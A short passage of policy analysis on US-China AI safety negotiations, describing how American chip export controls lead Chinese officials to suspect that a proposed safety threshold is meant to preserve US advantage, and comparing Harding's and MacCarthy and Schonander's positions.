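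Each government's reason strengthens the other's. When Washington defends its chip controls as a way to stay ahead, Chinese officials have grounds to think that a safety threshold would serve the same purpose. Harding advises the administration to reject any agreement that weakens those controls. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. That would protect the technical work from the dispute that dominated the Geneva talks, but China would still have its main reason to suspect that a threshold was meant to keep the US ahead.
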